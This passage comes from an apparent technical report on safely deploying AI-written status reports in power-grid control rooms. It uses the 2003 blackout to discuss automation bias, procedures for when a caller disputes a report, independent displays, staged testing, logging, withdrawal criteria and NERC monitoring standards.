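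The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. The gain breaks down like this:

| Type of event | Effect of the aid on correct responses |
|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | +11.2 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | −2.3 |
| 6 wrong recommendations | −3.9 |
| **Total** | **+5.0** |

This total gives every event the same weight. If an error caused by the aid did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary error, the aid would have done more harm than good. On a power grid, an unannounced event could be the loss of a main line. Having fixed code show must-carry warnings separately from the model's text is meant to keep the largest losses out of this total.

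A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 later experiments comparing different amounts of automation found that more automation tended to improve routine work, but made people worse at taking over after a failure and less aware of what the system was doing. The harm was most likely when a tool went beyond analysing information and began to select an action. This implies that a report that describes an overload is less risky than one that also recommends a response.

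In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that these results apply to complex workplaces. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students, and the other four show no consistent pattern. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator became more aware of the plant's state as the automation of procedures increased.

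That is a serious objection to using student results to predict how much a grid operator will miss. But Jamieson and Skraaning list no results for nuclear operators taking over after the automation failed. Only one of the four earlier experiments with non-students has such a result, and it found no effect. There is therefore the least evidence from professionals on the kind of failure that matters most here.

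Other research suggests that experts rely on aids less blindly. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Where studies did find the bias among such experts, it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

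The closest evidence on language models comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Physicians are experts with a stake in the answer, so experience alone may not protect grid operators from the same bias. A status report is easier to check than a diagnosis, though, because a grid operator can often compare a statement with a breaker position within seconds.

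GridOptions is one of the first AI decision tools in a grid control room, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). It isn't a status report, but it is a useful case to watch. It gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, so they can compare them and choose. However, a good plan missing from the list may be as easy to overlook as a missing alarm.

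### The case for giving operators an AI report

People also miss things without AI. In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid responded correctly to 82% of the ordinary events, compared with 94% for students with one. An operator at the end of a night shift, with 400 alarms arriving in ten minutes, may do much worse.

Medical results support the same conclusion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 senior medical students on a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, correct computer advice reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3%, while incorrect advice increased them by 33.3%. On those figures, advice that is right more than 47% of the time reduces missed errors overall. The drawback is that users would also accept false alerts, as the students did about two-thirds of the time in simple cases.

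BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a test in which 40 clinicians looked for knee injuries on scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than two per 100 scans. The AI prevented about five times that many errors.

An operator with a good AI report will probably notice more than one without it, but designers can't count on the operator to catch whatever the AI misses. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that a person with an aid usually performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone. If a model omits one important alarm in 1,000, the fact that a human checks every report is weak evidence that the operator will notice the omission.

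Fatigue also makes people worse at checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is generally reliable, they have several tasks and their shift is ending. It adds that people reportedly rely on the machine most when it labels a case normal. All these conditions apply to a tired grid operator reading an all-clear report.

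### When people stop believing warnings

Operators can also trust a tool too little. If most of its warnings turn out to be false, they learn to ignore the true ones too. A FirstEnergy staff member told investigators that it was not unusual for the alarms to run slowly or stop, and that their failure on 14 August was no surprise.

This matters most for the extra warnings that a model adds beyond the fixed list. A report every ten minutes makes 52,560 reports a year. Suppose 2% of them contain a false extra warning, and the model also flags nine real problems a year. The operator would see about 1,050 false warnings and nine real ones, so fewer than one in 100 would be real. For one in five to be real, only about one report in 1,460 could contain a false warning.

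Few models will meet that standard at first. Until a model does, its suggestions should appear without a sound, and staff should record which ones proved useful. Operators should check an AI suggestion before phoning a neighbouring grid operator about it, or the neighbour will start to discount their calls as well.

A true warning can also look false because it is extreme. At 15:35 on the day of the blackout, AEP asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of cuts in power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators were still trying to confirm the reason for such a large one when the line tripped for good. The cuts would have done little to reduce the overload, but the size of the request was a sign that something had gone badly wrong. A tool that hides "implausible" values could hide this kind of sign.

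### Which remedies help

**Forced acknowledgement** is the easiest remedy to add, but little evidence supports it. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. The prompt had no effect on missed events or on how often people followed wrong advice. Telling people during training that they must verify every recommendation didn't help either. BrainFacts reports a similar result from a hiring task, where reminding people that they were responsible for the decision made no difference.

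There is little reason to expect a compulsory click to work better than a prompt. With a report every ten minutes, an operator would click 72 times in a 12-hour shift. The clicks wouldn't show that anybody checked the report, though a utility may want them as a record of human oversight. If operators had to type in one current line flow from another display, they would at least have to look at that display. This would take time, so it suits the start of a shift better than an emergency.

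In the same experiment, adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second operator has other work. Two operators who read the same AI report should not count as two independent checks.

**Confidence scores** may not stop operators from following a wrong report. The students in the first experiment already believed that the aid was less reliable than it was, and still followed it when their gauges contradicted it. A score for a whole report also doesn't show which line to doubt. If a report has 13 statements and each is 98% likely to be right, there is a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. Nor can a score reveal an alarm that the report omits. The hiring research that BrainFacts describes found that several separate ratings worked better than one combined score. This suggests showing the age, source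 and margin of each reading.

The results on explanations conflict. Most of the explanation studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found automation bias, so an explanation does not prevent it. Some experts did better, perhaps because they knew the subject and cared about the result. In a control room, a useful explanation gives the operator something to check, such as "both breakers at Star are open". A fluent paragraph about why the grid is secure mainly adds reading, and could make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

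**Showing the raw data first** is sensible but hard during a flood of alarms, because nobody can read 400 alarms before the summary. The practical version is to add a map of the main lines to the must-carry warnings above the AI's text, so that operators see the most important facts before the model's interpretation of them.

Asking operators for their own assessment first is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think before they accept an answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes these methods as attempts to reduce overreliance. The case for using them in control rooms rests more on reasoning than on experiments. An operator who has just written "all main lines in service, worst failure Hanna-Juniper" has had to look at the grid, and will notice if the AI report differs.

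Questioning the report for two minutes an hour would take about 3% of a shift. Operators should do it at handover and at quiet times, but they should never have to do it before they can see an urgent warning.

In Skitka's study, participants whose training explained how people over-rely on aids followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "over-reliance" is a misleading name for some of these errors, because people can miss things for reasons other than trusting a tool too much. Training and new procedures don't address all of those reasons.

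### A display that does not depend on the AI

Many control rooms in 2003 had a map board, a wall diagram of every major line and power plant, but FirstEnergy's did not. The Task Force thought a board might have shown the operators where they had lost equipment. The EMS displays that still worked could have revealed the first lost line only if someone had searched them, and nobody had a reason to.

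A modern version can be a large screen, but it should take breaker positions and line flows directly from SCADA rather than through the alarm processor or the AI system. It should run on its own computer, show the time of the last scan and turn grey if the data stop. It should contain no AI-written text. A few readings should come by a separate route, such as a direct link from an instrument, so that operators can tell if SCADA has frozen.

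The display also needs to mark every line that has changed state in the past hour. When AEP called at 14:32 about the Star-South Canton line, the line had already reclosed, so a map of current status only would have shown it in service and made the caller seem wrong.

A wall display won't help if operators stop looking at it, as seems to have happened with FirstEnergy's strip charts. So control-room routines have to include checking the display, especially when someone outside the control room disagrees with the report.

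### What to do when a caller disagrees with the report

A call that contradicts the report should count as an event in its own right, like a tripped line. The operator's task is then to find out why the two disagree, which takes more than deciding which of them sounds more believable. A workable procedure is:

1. **Record the conflict** in an electronic log that every desk can see, with the time, the caller and the equipment. The software marks the AI report "disputed" for that area and withdraws any statement that the area is N-1 secure.
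2. **Start a heartbeat test** of the alarm processor and the AI report.
3. **Check the independent display** for the equipment the caller named and for the lines around it. Look for changes in the past hour as well as the present state.
4. **Call back** and ask what the caller can see, when it happened and whether it comes from an instrument, a person on site or a computer model.
5. **After five minutes without an explanation, fall back to manual monitoring.** One operator reads every main line from the independent display at fixed intervals, and another tells the reliability coordinator and the neighbouring control rooms.
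6. **Close the conflict** only when somebody has found its cause.

The check has to cover nearby lines because a caller can report a real fault but get details wrong, such as which line it is on. The tree-trimming crew saw a real fault when a tree touched the Hanna-Juniper line, but they named Eastlake-Juniper. FirstEnergy's operator saw power flowing on Eastlake-Juniper, and the report only added to the confusion.

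The five-minute limit is a judgement, and each utility should adjust it to its own equipment. It leaves most of the 30 minutes that operators had to restore N-1 security. Three false conflicts a day would take one operator only about 15 minutes in total.

On 14 August, the call at 14:32 would have started the procedure. A heartbeat test would have failed within a minute or two, and manual monitoring could have begun by 14:37, 28 minutes before the first main line tripped. Even if the operators had ignored that call and followed the procedure only at 15:19, checking the main lines would have shown them that Harding-Chamberlin was out of service. They would then have had about 13 minutes before they lost Hanna-Juniper, though it is less certain that they would have used those minutes well.

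The procedure has to cover reliability coordinators too. PJM saw a possible overload on the Sammis-Star line at 15:48 and phoned MISO about the loss of Star-South Canton, but their figures for the flow on Sammis-Star did not match, and they wondered whether the lost line had come back. PJM called FirstEnergy eight minutes later. NERC found that the two coordinators had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one saw in the other's area, and counted this among the causes of the blackout. When two coordinators' figures disagree, they should call the line's owner at once and try to reconcile the numbers afterwards.

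### When the neighbour has the same blind spot

AEP's calls were good evidence because they reported readings from AEP's own equipment at the other end of the line, which a fault in FirstEnergy's computers could not have affected. MISO received measurements from FirstEnergy's EMS but processed them with its own software, so it was a useful check on FirstEnergy's alarm processor but a poor one on the measurements.

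Suppose two control rooms each miss one outage in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss the same outage one time in 400. But if four-fifths of each room's errors come from a shared data feed, both miss about one outage in 25. The second control room would then add very little protection, even if its operators sincerely confirmed that everything was normal.

Language models could create the same problem in a less obvious way. Two utilities that buy the same reporting tool may have separate data, but the model may tend to skip the same kind of alarm at both. Operators should therefore check each other's reports by sharing readings and saying where they took them, as in "Our breaker at South Canton opened at 14:27." A statement such as "Our report shows nothing unusual" may repeat the same mistake.

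Utilities can find these overlaps in advance by listing the measurements, network model, software supplier and language model they share with each neighbour. The list belongs beside the phone numbers, so the operator knows which neighbour can give an independent answer.

### Practice without the AI

FirstEnergy's operators learned on the job, where they had never faced a major disturbance. They had no simulator training or formal preparation for recognising an emergency. A dependable AI report could leave operators with even less experience of working without help. If the report were unavailable for 42 minutes a year, about the same as an average EMS, and five crews shared the shifts, each crew would work without it for about eight minutes a year.

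Utilities therefore have to schedule the practice. One way is to hide the AI report from the operators for an hour or two on a quiet shift each month, while someone else keeps watching it in another room. The operators run the grid from the independent display and the ordinary alarm list, then write their own summary at the end. Comparing their summary with the AI's may show what each missed.

Operators should do the harder exercise in a simulator, where a mistake does no damage. The AI report describes a normal grid and the alarms have stopped, but callers report trouble. Instructors can use the calls from 2003 almost unchanged, including the tree crew that names the wrong line and the neighbouring utility that starts to doubt a correct reading. They should also include mistaken calls, so that operators learn to investigate a conflict without automatically believing the caller.

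Logs can show when operators are losing the habit of checking. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support, including AI advice. The simulator logged how quickly they reacted, which displays and procedures they opened and how they handled alarms. Some of these measures helped predict whether a person would respond correctly to an emergency.

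A control room could collect similar data without asking operators to wear sensors. If a crew used to open the main-line display 20 times a shift and now opens it twice, the crew needs another practice session, even if the AI report has been right every time.

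## Testing an AI status report before and during use

Even with every safeguard described so far, a utility has to test its AI status report in four stages to learn how it would perform in an emergency. Engineers first replay past disturbances, then deliberately break the data feeds, and then run the report beside the existing tools without showing it to operators. Finally, operators use it in a simulator where it is sometimes wrong. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight partner agencies, recommends a similar progression. Testing starts on simple test equipment, moves to realistic systems that are not in service, and only then reaches the live control system.

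### What to measure

The utility should set its thresholds before the first test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. These are suggestions:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Must-carry warnings reported | Events with every warning shown correctly, divided by all events | No misses in 3,000 simulated events or in any real event on record |
| Delay | Time from the data reaching the control centre to the warning appearing, in the slowest case | 10 seconds for an alarm, one minute for a standing condition |
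| False all-clears | Number per operating hour, and per hour with a warning present or data missing | None |
| Traceable statements | Statements that match a stored reading or program result, divided by all statements | 100% for fixed text and numbers, 99% for the model's commentary |
| Detection of a failed report | Time from the first wrong statement until an operator questions it | Every crew within 10 minutes |

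An average accuracy figure would hide most of these failures. A report that handled 392 routine alarms correctly but left out the eight important ones would be 98% accurate. If must-carry warnings applied for 80 hours a year, a report that always read "grid normal" would be right 99% of the time.

Average delays are also misleading. If nine warnings appear after five seconds and a tenth takes 30 minutes, the mean is about three minutes. But if the tenth had reported the loss of FirstEnergy's first line, it would have appeared after the company lost its second.

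In the Greek trial, Mylonas and colleagues found an overall success rate of 93.7%, but the rate was 100% on questions about the network's layout and 86.7% on tasks that needed several steps. A utility needs separate results for each type of event and a list of every miss.

The rate of false all-clears needs to be calculated over all hours and over only the hours when a warning was present. Suppose a system gives two false all-clears in a year, and a warning was present for 80 of the year's 8,760 hours. The rate is one per 4,380 hours overall, but one per 40 hours with a warning. The overall rate alone would make the fault seem rare.

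### Replaying past disturbances

In a replay, the tool must receive only what the control room had at each moment, in the order it arrived, and not facts that investigators established later, such as the tree contacts. For 14 August 2003, the alarm log must end at 14:14 while breaker positions and measurements keep arriving. A utility without the original SCADA records can generate readings with a power-flow program and check them against the flows that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published.

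Engineers write the answer key before the first run. Part of it might look like this:

| Time | What the tool receives | What the report has to show | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | No new alarms | By 14:20, that the alarm processor has failed its test | "No significant alarms" |
| 14:27 | Star-South Canton opens and recloses | That the line tripped and reclosed without an alarm | Nothing, because the line is back in service |
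| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin opens | Line out of service, N-1 security not known | "All loadings within limits" |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper opens | Both lines out, and any line now above its rating | Only the newer loss |

A program then scores each of the 111 minutes from 14:14 to 16:05 as correct, late, incomplete or a false all-clear. The timing of the errors matters more than the total score. A report that was wrong only from 14:14 to 14:25 would score 100 out of 111 and still give operators 40 minutes' notice before they lost a main line. A report that was wrong only from 15:32 to 15:43 would get the same score but hide the loss of two main lines.

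The scoring program should use stored records rather than the model's account of what it did, as in the Greek trial. When an answer in that trial was too unclear to score automatically, two of the researchers judged it separately, without knowing which version of the system had produced it. Mylonas and colleagues also checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with the program on all of them.

The replay set should include the disturbances of 2011, 2021 and 2025 and every incident in the utility's own archive. It should also include stormy days that ended without trouble, because otherwise a report that always warned of disaster would pass. Synthetic data can help at the start. CSIRO says the team on the Australian alarm project developed its programs on 5.8 million synthetic alarms before testing them on real ones from AEMO.

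### Disguising a famous blackout

The inquiry into the 2003 blackout is public and widely quoted, so most language models have probably seen it in training. Given the line names Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper, a model could write about trees and a coming collapse from memory. It would then score well on a test that it might fail if the grid were unfamiliar.

To keep the AI from recognising a past blackout used as a test, engineers should start by changing the date and the names of lines, substations and companies. Shifting every time by the same amount keeps the intervals intact. These changes may not be enough, because three lines tripping at 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings within 40 minutes is a recognisable pattern. It is safer to rebuild the sequence on a different network model, with the same kinds of failure but new flows and a new order. In some versions, the third line should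 stay in service and the grid should survive, because an AI that relies on memory of the real event will tend to predict a blackout anyway.

To check the disguise, engineers can give the model the first half-hour of disguised data and ask which historical event it resembles. They can also compare the model's scores on the original and disguised versions. If it scores clearly higher on the original, it is probably drawing on memory, and only the disguised result should count. If the tool can search documents, engineers also have to remove the inquiry reports from the collection it searches.

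The supplier's developers know the famous blackouts and may have tuned the tool to handle them, so the utility should keep some test scenarios secret from the supplier.

### Breaking the feeds on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately damaging the tool's data to see how the report changes. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on AI assistants that help relieve overloaded lines, notes that missing or wrong data can be common on real grids. It also notes that programs trained on data can react badly to input changes too small for a person to notice.

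| Fault | How to inject it | What the report should show |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm feed stops | Block the alarm log but keep the measurements | A fixed notice after one missed heartbeat test, and never "no alarms" |
| Values freeze | Repeat one snapshot, first with its old times and then with new ones | The age of the values, or a conflict with another source |
| A line's status disappears | Delete the breaker positions at both ends | "Position unknown", with no claim of N-1 security |
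| A server restarts | Trip a main line while the server is down | The lost line, as soon as the report returns |
| Alarms flood in | Send 400 in ten minutes, with eight important ones at random places | All eight, and a count that adds up to 400 |

The frozen snapshot with new timestamps is the hardest of these to catch, because it passes an age check. Engineers should also combine faults, since FirstEnergy lost its alarms, two servers and a main line within an hour. The tests should include harmless changes too, such as reordering the alarms or altering a reading by 0.1%, which should leave the must-carry warnings unchanged.

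The tests also need to be checked. In the Greek trial, the test program introduced each fault before a run and did not score the run if the fault never reached the system. Otherwise, a run in which the fault failed to start would count as a pass. A test that still passes when its safeguard is off isn't testing that safeguard. Mylonas and colleagues also switched off one safeguard at a time. With the request format check off, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through. Without the five-step limit, one run made 14 calls to other programs.

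With every safeguard on, a service failed in 40 runs, and all 40 ended with the correct notice. Lim and colleagues report that their reactor assistant flagged negative flow rates and reversed temperatures, but they tested this in a single case study.

Fault injection needs a test system that cannot affect the real grid. Akhtar and colleagues validated their battery tool with a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which physical equipment exchanges signals with a simulated network. The simulated grid should also be hard to operate. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) describes adding transmission and generator limits to a standard test grid, because a grid with congestion and reactive-power problems is disproportionately harder to run. On an easier grid, a report would rarely have a breach of N-1 security to describe.

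### Running beside the existing tools

The report next runs on live data for several months, and only engineers can see it. If operators could read it, they might act on unproven output, and it would be harder to tell what they would have noticed on their own. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system standing access to that network. This makes it less likely that a fault in the trial will disturb the EMS.

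Each day an engineer compares the reports with the alarm log, the operators' log and a list of must-carry warnings that a separate program derives from raw SCADA data. That list is essential because the logs leave out whatever the alarm processor and the operators missed. FirstEnergy's alarm log for the afternoon of the blackout would have matched a report that nothing had happened. When the records disagree, the engineer has to find out which is right, and some of the errors will be in the older tools.

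The trial should cover at least a storm season, some sunny days with low demand and a planned EMS outage. It should also count the false warnings the AI report adds, before they can annoy anyone. CISA advises comparing that count with the number of real warnings.

Even a long trial gives only moderate assurance that false all-clears are rare. If none occurs in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour. A year without one therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three a year.

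### Drills with a report that is sometimes wrong

Published trials offer little evidence on whether operators would notice a failed report. In the Greek study, a test program took the operator's place. *Grid-Orch* (2026), which describes an assistant for local power networks, leaves formal studies of users' error rates and completion times to future work. A utility will have to collect this evidence in its own simulator.

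Each crew works several simulated shifts, and the AI report is correct in all but one. In that shift, it might leave out a tripped line, repeat old values or give a false cause. The instructor records when the first error appears and when someone questions it. Other crews face the same disturbance without an AI report, which shows whether the tool helps overall.

If the report is often wrong during drills, operators will expect a trap, so errors should be rare and each drill should be long enough for operators to settle into a routine. Even then, they will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

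The results should include crews that never notice the error. Suppose six crews receive a report that omits a lost line. Four notice after 2, 3, 4 and 6 minutes, and two still haven't noticed when the drill ends after 30. The average of the recorded times is under four minutes, but a third of the crews failed. It would be less misleading to report that four of six crews noticed within ten minutes. Noticing at ten minutes would have left operators in 2003 with 20 of the 30 minutes they had to make the grid N-1 secure again.

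### How many events are enough

If a report misses a fraction p of events, the chance that it handles n independent events without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Events without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
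| 1 | 95% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 118 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Rojas and colleagues tested their grid-repair agent on 39 failures across three standard test grids. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the agent's error rate was below 7.4%, with 95% confidence.

A single miss in 300 events raises the bound to about 1.6%, and a utility would need about 470 events with only one miss to support "below 1%". After fixing the fault, the utility can't keep counting the earlier successes, because the fix may have broken something else. It has to restart the count for the new version, with events that engineers did not use while fixing it.

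The formula requires independent events, but alarms within one disturbance are not independent. Suppose a report handles ten storms with 30 important alarms each. Counting 300 alarms gives "below 1%". But if the model tends to fail on a whole storm at once, perhaps because the input is too long, the utility has only ten independent events and can claim only "below 26%".

The 590 runs in the main Greek test were 118 tasks repeated five times each, and Mylonas and colleagues caution that the repetitions are not independent draws from live operation. If the 40 clean runs with a failed service were independent, they would support a failure rate below 7%. But they came from only eight tasks, and eight successes support only a rate below 31%.

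Real disturbances are too rare to supply these samples. A utility with 30 main-line trips a year would need ten years to collect 300 and a century to collect 3,000, and it will have replaced the model long before then.

Ten such utilities could collect 300 trips in a year if they all used the same version of the tool. Sharing would help small utilities most. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues observe in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025) that large utilities can experiment on their own testbeds and with research partners. Small utilities have less freedom to experiment and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed.

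Most of the sample therefore has to come from simulation. A simulator can trip every line at many levels of demand to test whether the fixed code displays the right warning each time. It can also produce combinations of failures that have never occurred.

A simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of. If it shares a network model with the reporting tool, a switch missing from both, like the coupler at Ernestinovo, will never cause a failed test. If the tool's errors depend on the type of scenario, 3,000 variations on 20 basic scenarios may provide little more evidence than 20 events.

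The utility should report the simulated and real results separately. Zero misses in 3,000 simulated events supports a miss rate below 0.1% in the simulator, if those events are independent, while zero misses in 42 real events supports a rate below about 7% on the real grid.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the tool and grid data tested. In the Greek trial, Mylonas and colleagues ran four models with identical prompts and software, and success rates on ordinary tasks ranged from 87.1% to 92.5%. The smallest model, which the team had used to develop the system, did best. Switching to a larger model can therefore make a report worse, at least until engineers adjust the prompt.

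| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All replays and fault tests, a month of parallel running and a drill for each crew |
| Prompt or template | All replays and fault tests, and a week of parallel running |
| EMS or SCADA software | All fault tests, and replays in the new data format |
| New line, substation or alarm limit | Replays and fault tests that involve the equipment |

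Replays and fault tests should run automatically overnight, so that nobody has a reason to skip them. They should also run every month even if there has been no known change, because a supplier might update a model on its own servers without telling the utility. The contract should lock the model version and require notice of updates. CISA also recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Staff should add every failure they find in live use to the replay set.

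### Records for a later inquiry

The expert who spoke to Wilden in October 2026 doubted that most utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with a broader finding reported by Geller (2026) in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*. Three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the activities of accounts belonging to AI tools, though that figure is not specific to utilities.

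What a tool leaves out is especially easy to lose. Utility Dive gives the example of a security program that reduces 10,000 events a day to 500, and asks whether the utility could explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. An inquiry would ask the same about an alarm summary. For each report, the utility therefore needs to keep:

- the exact input to the model, including the prompt, times and data-quality flags
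- the versions of the model, prompt, templates and network model
- the model's output before any checks, and whatever the checks blocked or changed
- the text that appeared on the screen, when it appeared and which displays the operator opened
- every alarm left out, and the rule or program that left it out

Keeping the raw data behind each report is practical. The Greek system already stores each request, blocked action and answer with the raw data behind them. Shah and colleagues link every score on aLLarMa's public results page to a raw test log. The data also takes up little space. If a report draws on 2,000 readings and 400 alarms at 100 bytes each, a year of reports at ten-minute intervals takes about 13 gigabytes.

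The records should be on a separate computer, because the failure under investigation may also disable the reporting server. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from those of people and other programs.

Investigators will find it harder to establish why a report said what it did. Fixed code can record which rule grouped an alarm under a given line. A language model leaves no such record, and running it again may produce different text. But if investigators have the exact input and model version, they can run it a hundred times and see how often the error recurs.

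Twice a year, someone who didn't build the tool should pick an old report at random and reconstruct it from the records alone. This lets staff find any missing records before an inquiry needs them.

### When to withdraw the report

CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to tools without AI. The utility should write these down before live use begins and let the shift supervisor apply them without asking permission. Four conditions justify immediate withdrawal:

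- a false all-clear has reached the screen
- a must-carry warning was missing, or later than its threshold
- an untested version is running
- the system has stopped keeping records

Slower changes call for a review, such as a rise in false extra warnings or crews taking longer to notice errors in drills.

Withdrawing the AI after one false all-clear is reasonable, even though every tool makes mistakes, because a second false all-clear could do far more harm than a few weeks without the AI. Withdrawal removes only the model's text. The must-carry warnings, the independent display and the ordinary alarm list all stay, and operators who practise without the AI every month can manage without it for that long.

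A strict rule gives staff who like the tool a reason to keep quiet about its errors. The program that derived must-carry warnings from SCADA during the trial should therefore keep running in live use and record every mismatch automatically.

The status report should go back into use only after engineers have found the cause, added the event to the replay set and confirmed that whatever they changed passes the retest.

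## Rules for monitoring tools and responsibility for AI reports

A utility that tests its AI status report thoroughly still has to satisfy its regulators. The most relevant North American rules grew out of the 2003 blackout. They cover data quality, alarm failures and regular assessments of the grid, but none mentions AI.

### How the findings became duties

NERC concluded in 2004 that inadequate tools and backups had left operators unaware of the state of the grid. Recommendation 10 of its report gave a committee one year to define the minimum capabilities for critical functions. The committee had to consider, among other things, how a state estimator presents its results and how staff investigate a contingency study that fails to converge. NERC's policies at the time described the results analysis should achieve but did not specify the tools, and the investigators listed this as a deficiency.

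Those policies were not legally enforceable either. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC now writes the standards, FERC approves them, and the owners, operators and users of the US high-voltage grid must comply. The first standards became mandatory in 2007.

Rules on monitoring tools took another decade, as NERC (2016) recounts in its petition for FERC's approval. FERC had told NERC to require a minimum set of tools, but explained that it meant capabilities rather than specific products, which could become obsolete. In 2008 a NERC task force recommended requiring five tools: alarm tools, telemetry systems, the topology processor, the state estimator and contingency analysis. NERC paused the drafting in 2011, and the team that resumed it in 2015 wrote "technology-neutral"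 standards instead of a list of tools. The standards took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout.

NERC proposed a "medium" risk rating for all the new requirements, arguing that they had no direct connection to the critical areas identified in the Task Force's report. That is hard to reconcile with NERC's own 2004 report, whose list of causes begins with FirstEnergy's lack of any system to detect an alarm failure. FERC made NERC raise the rating for data quality to "high", but the alarm requirement for reliability coordinators is still rated "medium". The rating is one factor in determining a penalty.

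### What the standards require

The standards divide the grid operator's job between a transmission operator, which runs the lines, and a balancing authority, which matches generation to demand. Standard TOP-010 covers both, and IRO-018 sets matching duties for reliability coordinators. The current text of IRO-018, NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, has three requirements:

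1. A procedure for judging the quality of real-time data, showing it to the operator and dealing with problems that affect assessments.
2. A similar procedure for the quality of the analysis used in those assessments.
3. A monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

In its petition, NERC gives examples of what the procedures might check. Poor data include values that have not updated in time and values that someone entered by hand in place of a measurement. The quality of an analysis may depend on how many of the possible failures the program tested. The alarm monitor can be a separate system or part of the existing one, but it has to keep working if the alarm processor stalls.

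Two other standards, TOP-001 for transmission operators and IRO-008 for reliability coordinators, require a "Real-time Assessment" at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses real-time data to evaluate the grid's present condition and its condition after a possible failure.

The duty continues when the tools fail. NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) lists several alternatives. A transmission operator can rely on its coordinator's tools if those tools represent its area accurately, run studies offline with whatever data it has, or send staff to substations to read the equipment. A company that loses its whole EMS has up to two hours to put its backup plan fully into operation and must complete about four assessments in that time. Calhoun and Thiry advise control rooms to assign roles for these backup assessments and practise them. An AI status report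 therefore can't be a utility's only way of assessing the grid.

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the current text of TOP-001, adds duties that could affect an AI tool. The table's middle column lists what the standards require, and the last column is interpretation.

| Subject | Text | Probable meaning for an AI status report |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Show the operator the quality of real-time data | The report needs data-quality flags if operators use it in place of displays that have them |
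| Analysis quality | Show the quality of the analysis behind an assessment | "N-1 secure" needs the number of failures tested and solved |
| Outages of monitoring or assessment capabilities | Notify the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of all planned outages, and of unplanned ones of 30 minutes or more | Even a ten-minute planned outage to change the model needs notice, if operators rely on the report for monitoring |
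| Maintenance of those capabilities | Give operators the authority to approve it | A supplier can't update the model overnight without the control room's approval |
| Conflicting operating limits | Use the most restrictive limit | If the report quotes a higher limit than another valid source, the operator has to use the lower one |

### Is the AI layer part of the alarm processor?

The standards do not define "alarm processor", so whether a model counts as part of one is a matter of interpretation. The most sensible test is what happens to the alarms if the model fails. A model that writes a summary beside a complete alarm list is outside the alarm processor, because the operator still receives every alarm. If the model selects which alarms the operator sees, it performs part of the alarm processor's function, and the required monitor should cover it too. Displaying must-carry warnings through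 fixed code avoids most of this problem.

The AI layer fits more easily into the wider category of real-time monitoring. In NERC's petition, monitoring includes displaying operating data and alerting operators, and a status report does both. On that reading, the duties on outages and maintenance apply to the AI layer.

While an AI report tool is new, a utility can reasonably argue that it loses no monitoring capability when the report is down, because the ordinary displays still work. The argument is weaker if display logs show that operators have stopped opening those displays.

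### Can a summary count as the required assessment?

A summary of the alarm list cannot meet the definition, because the text requires an evaluation of what could happen after the next failure.

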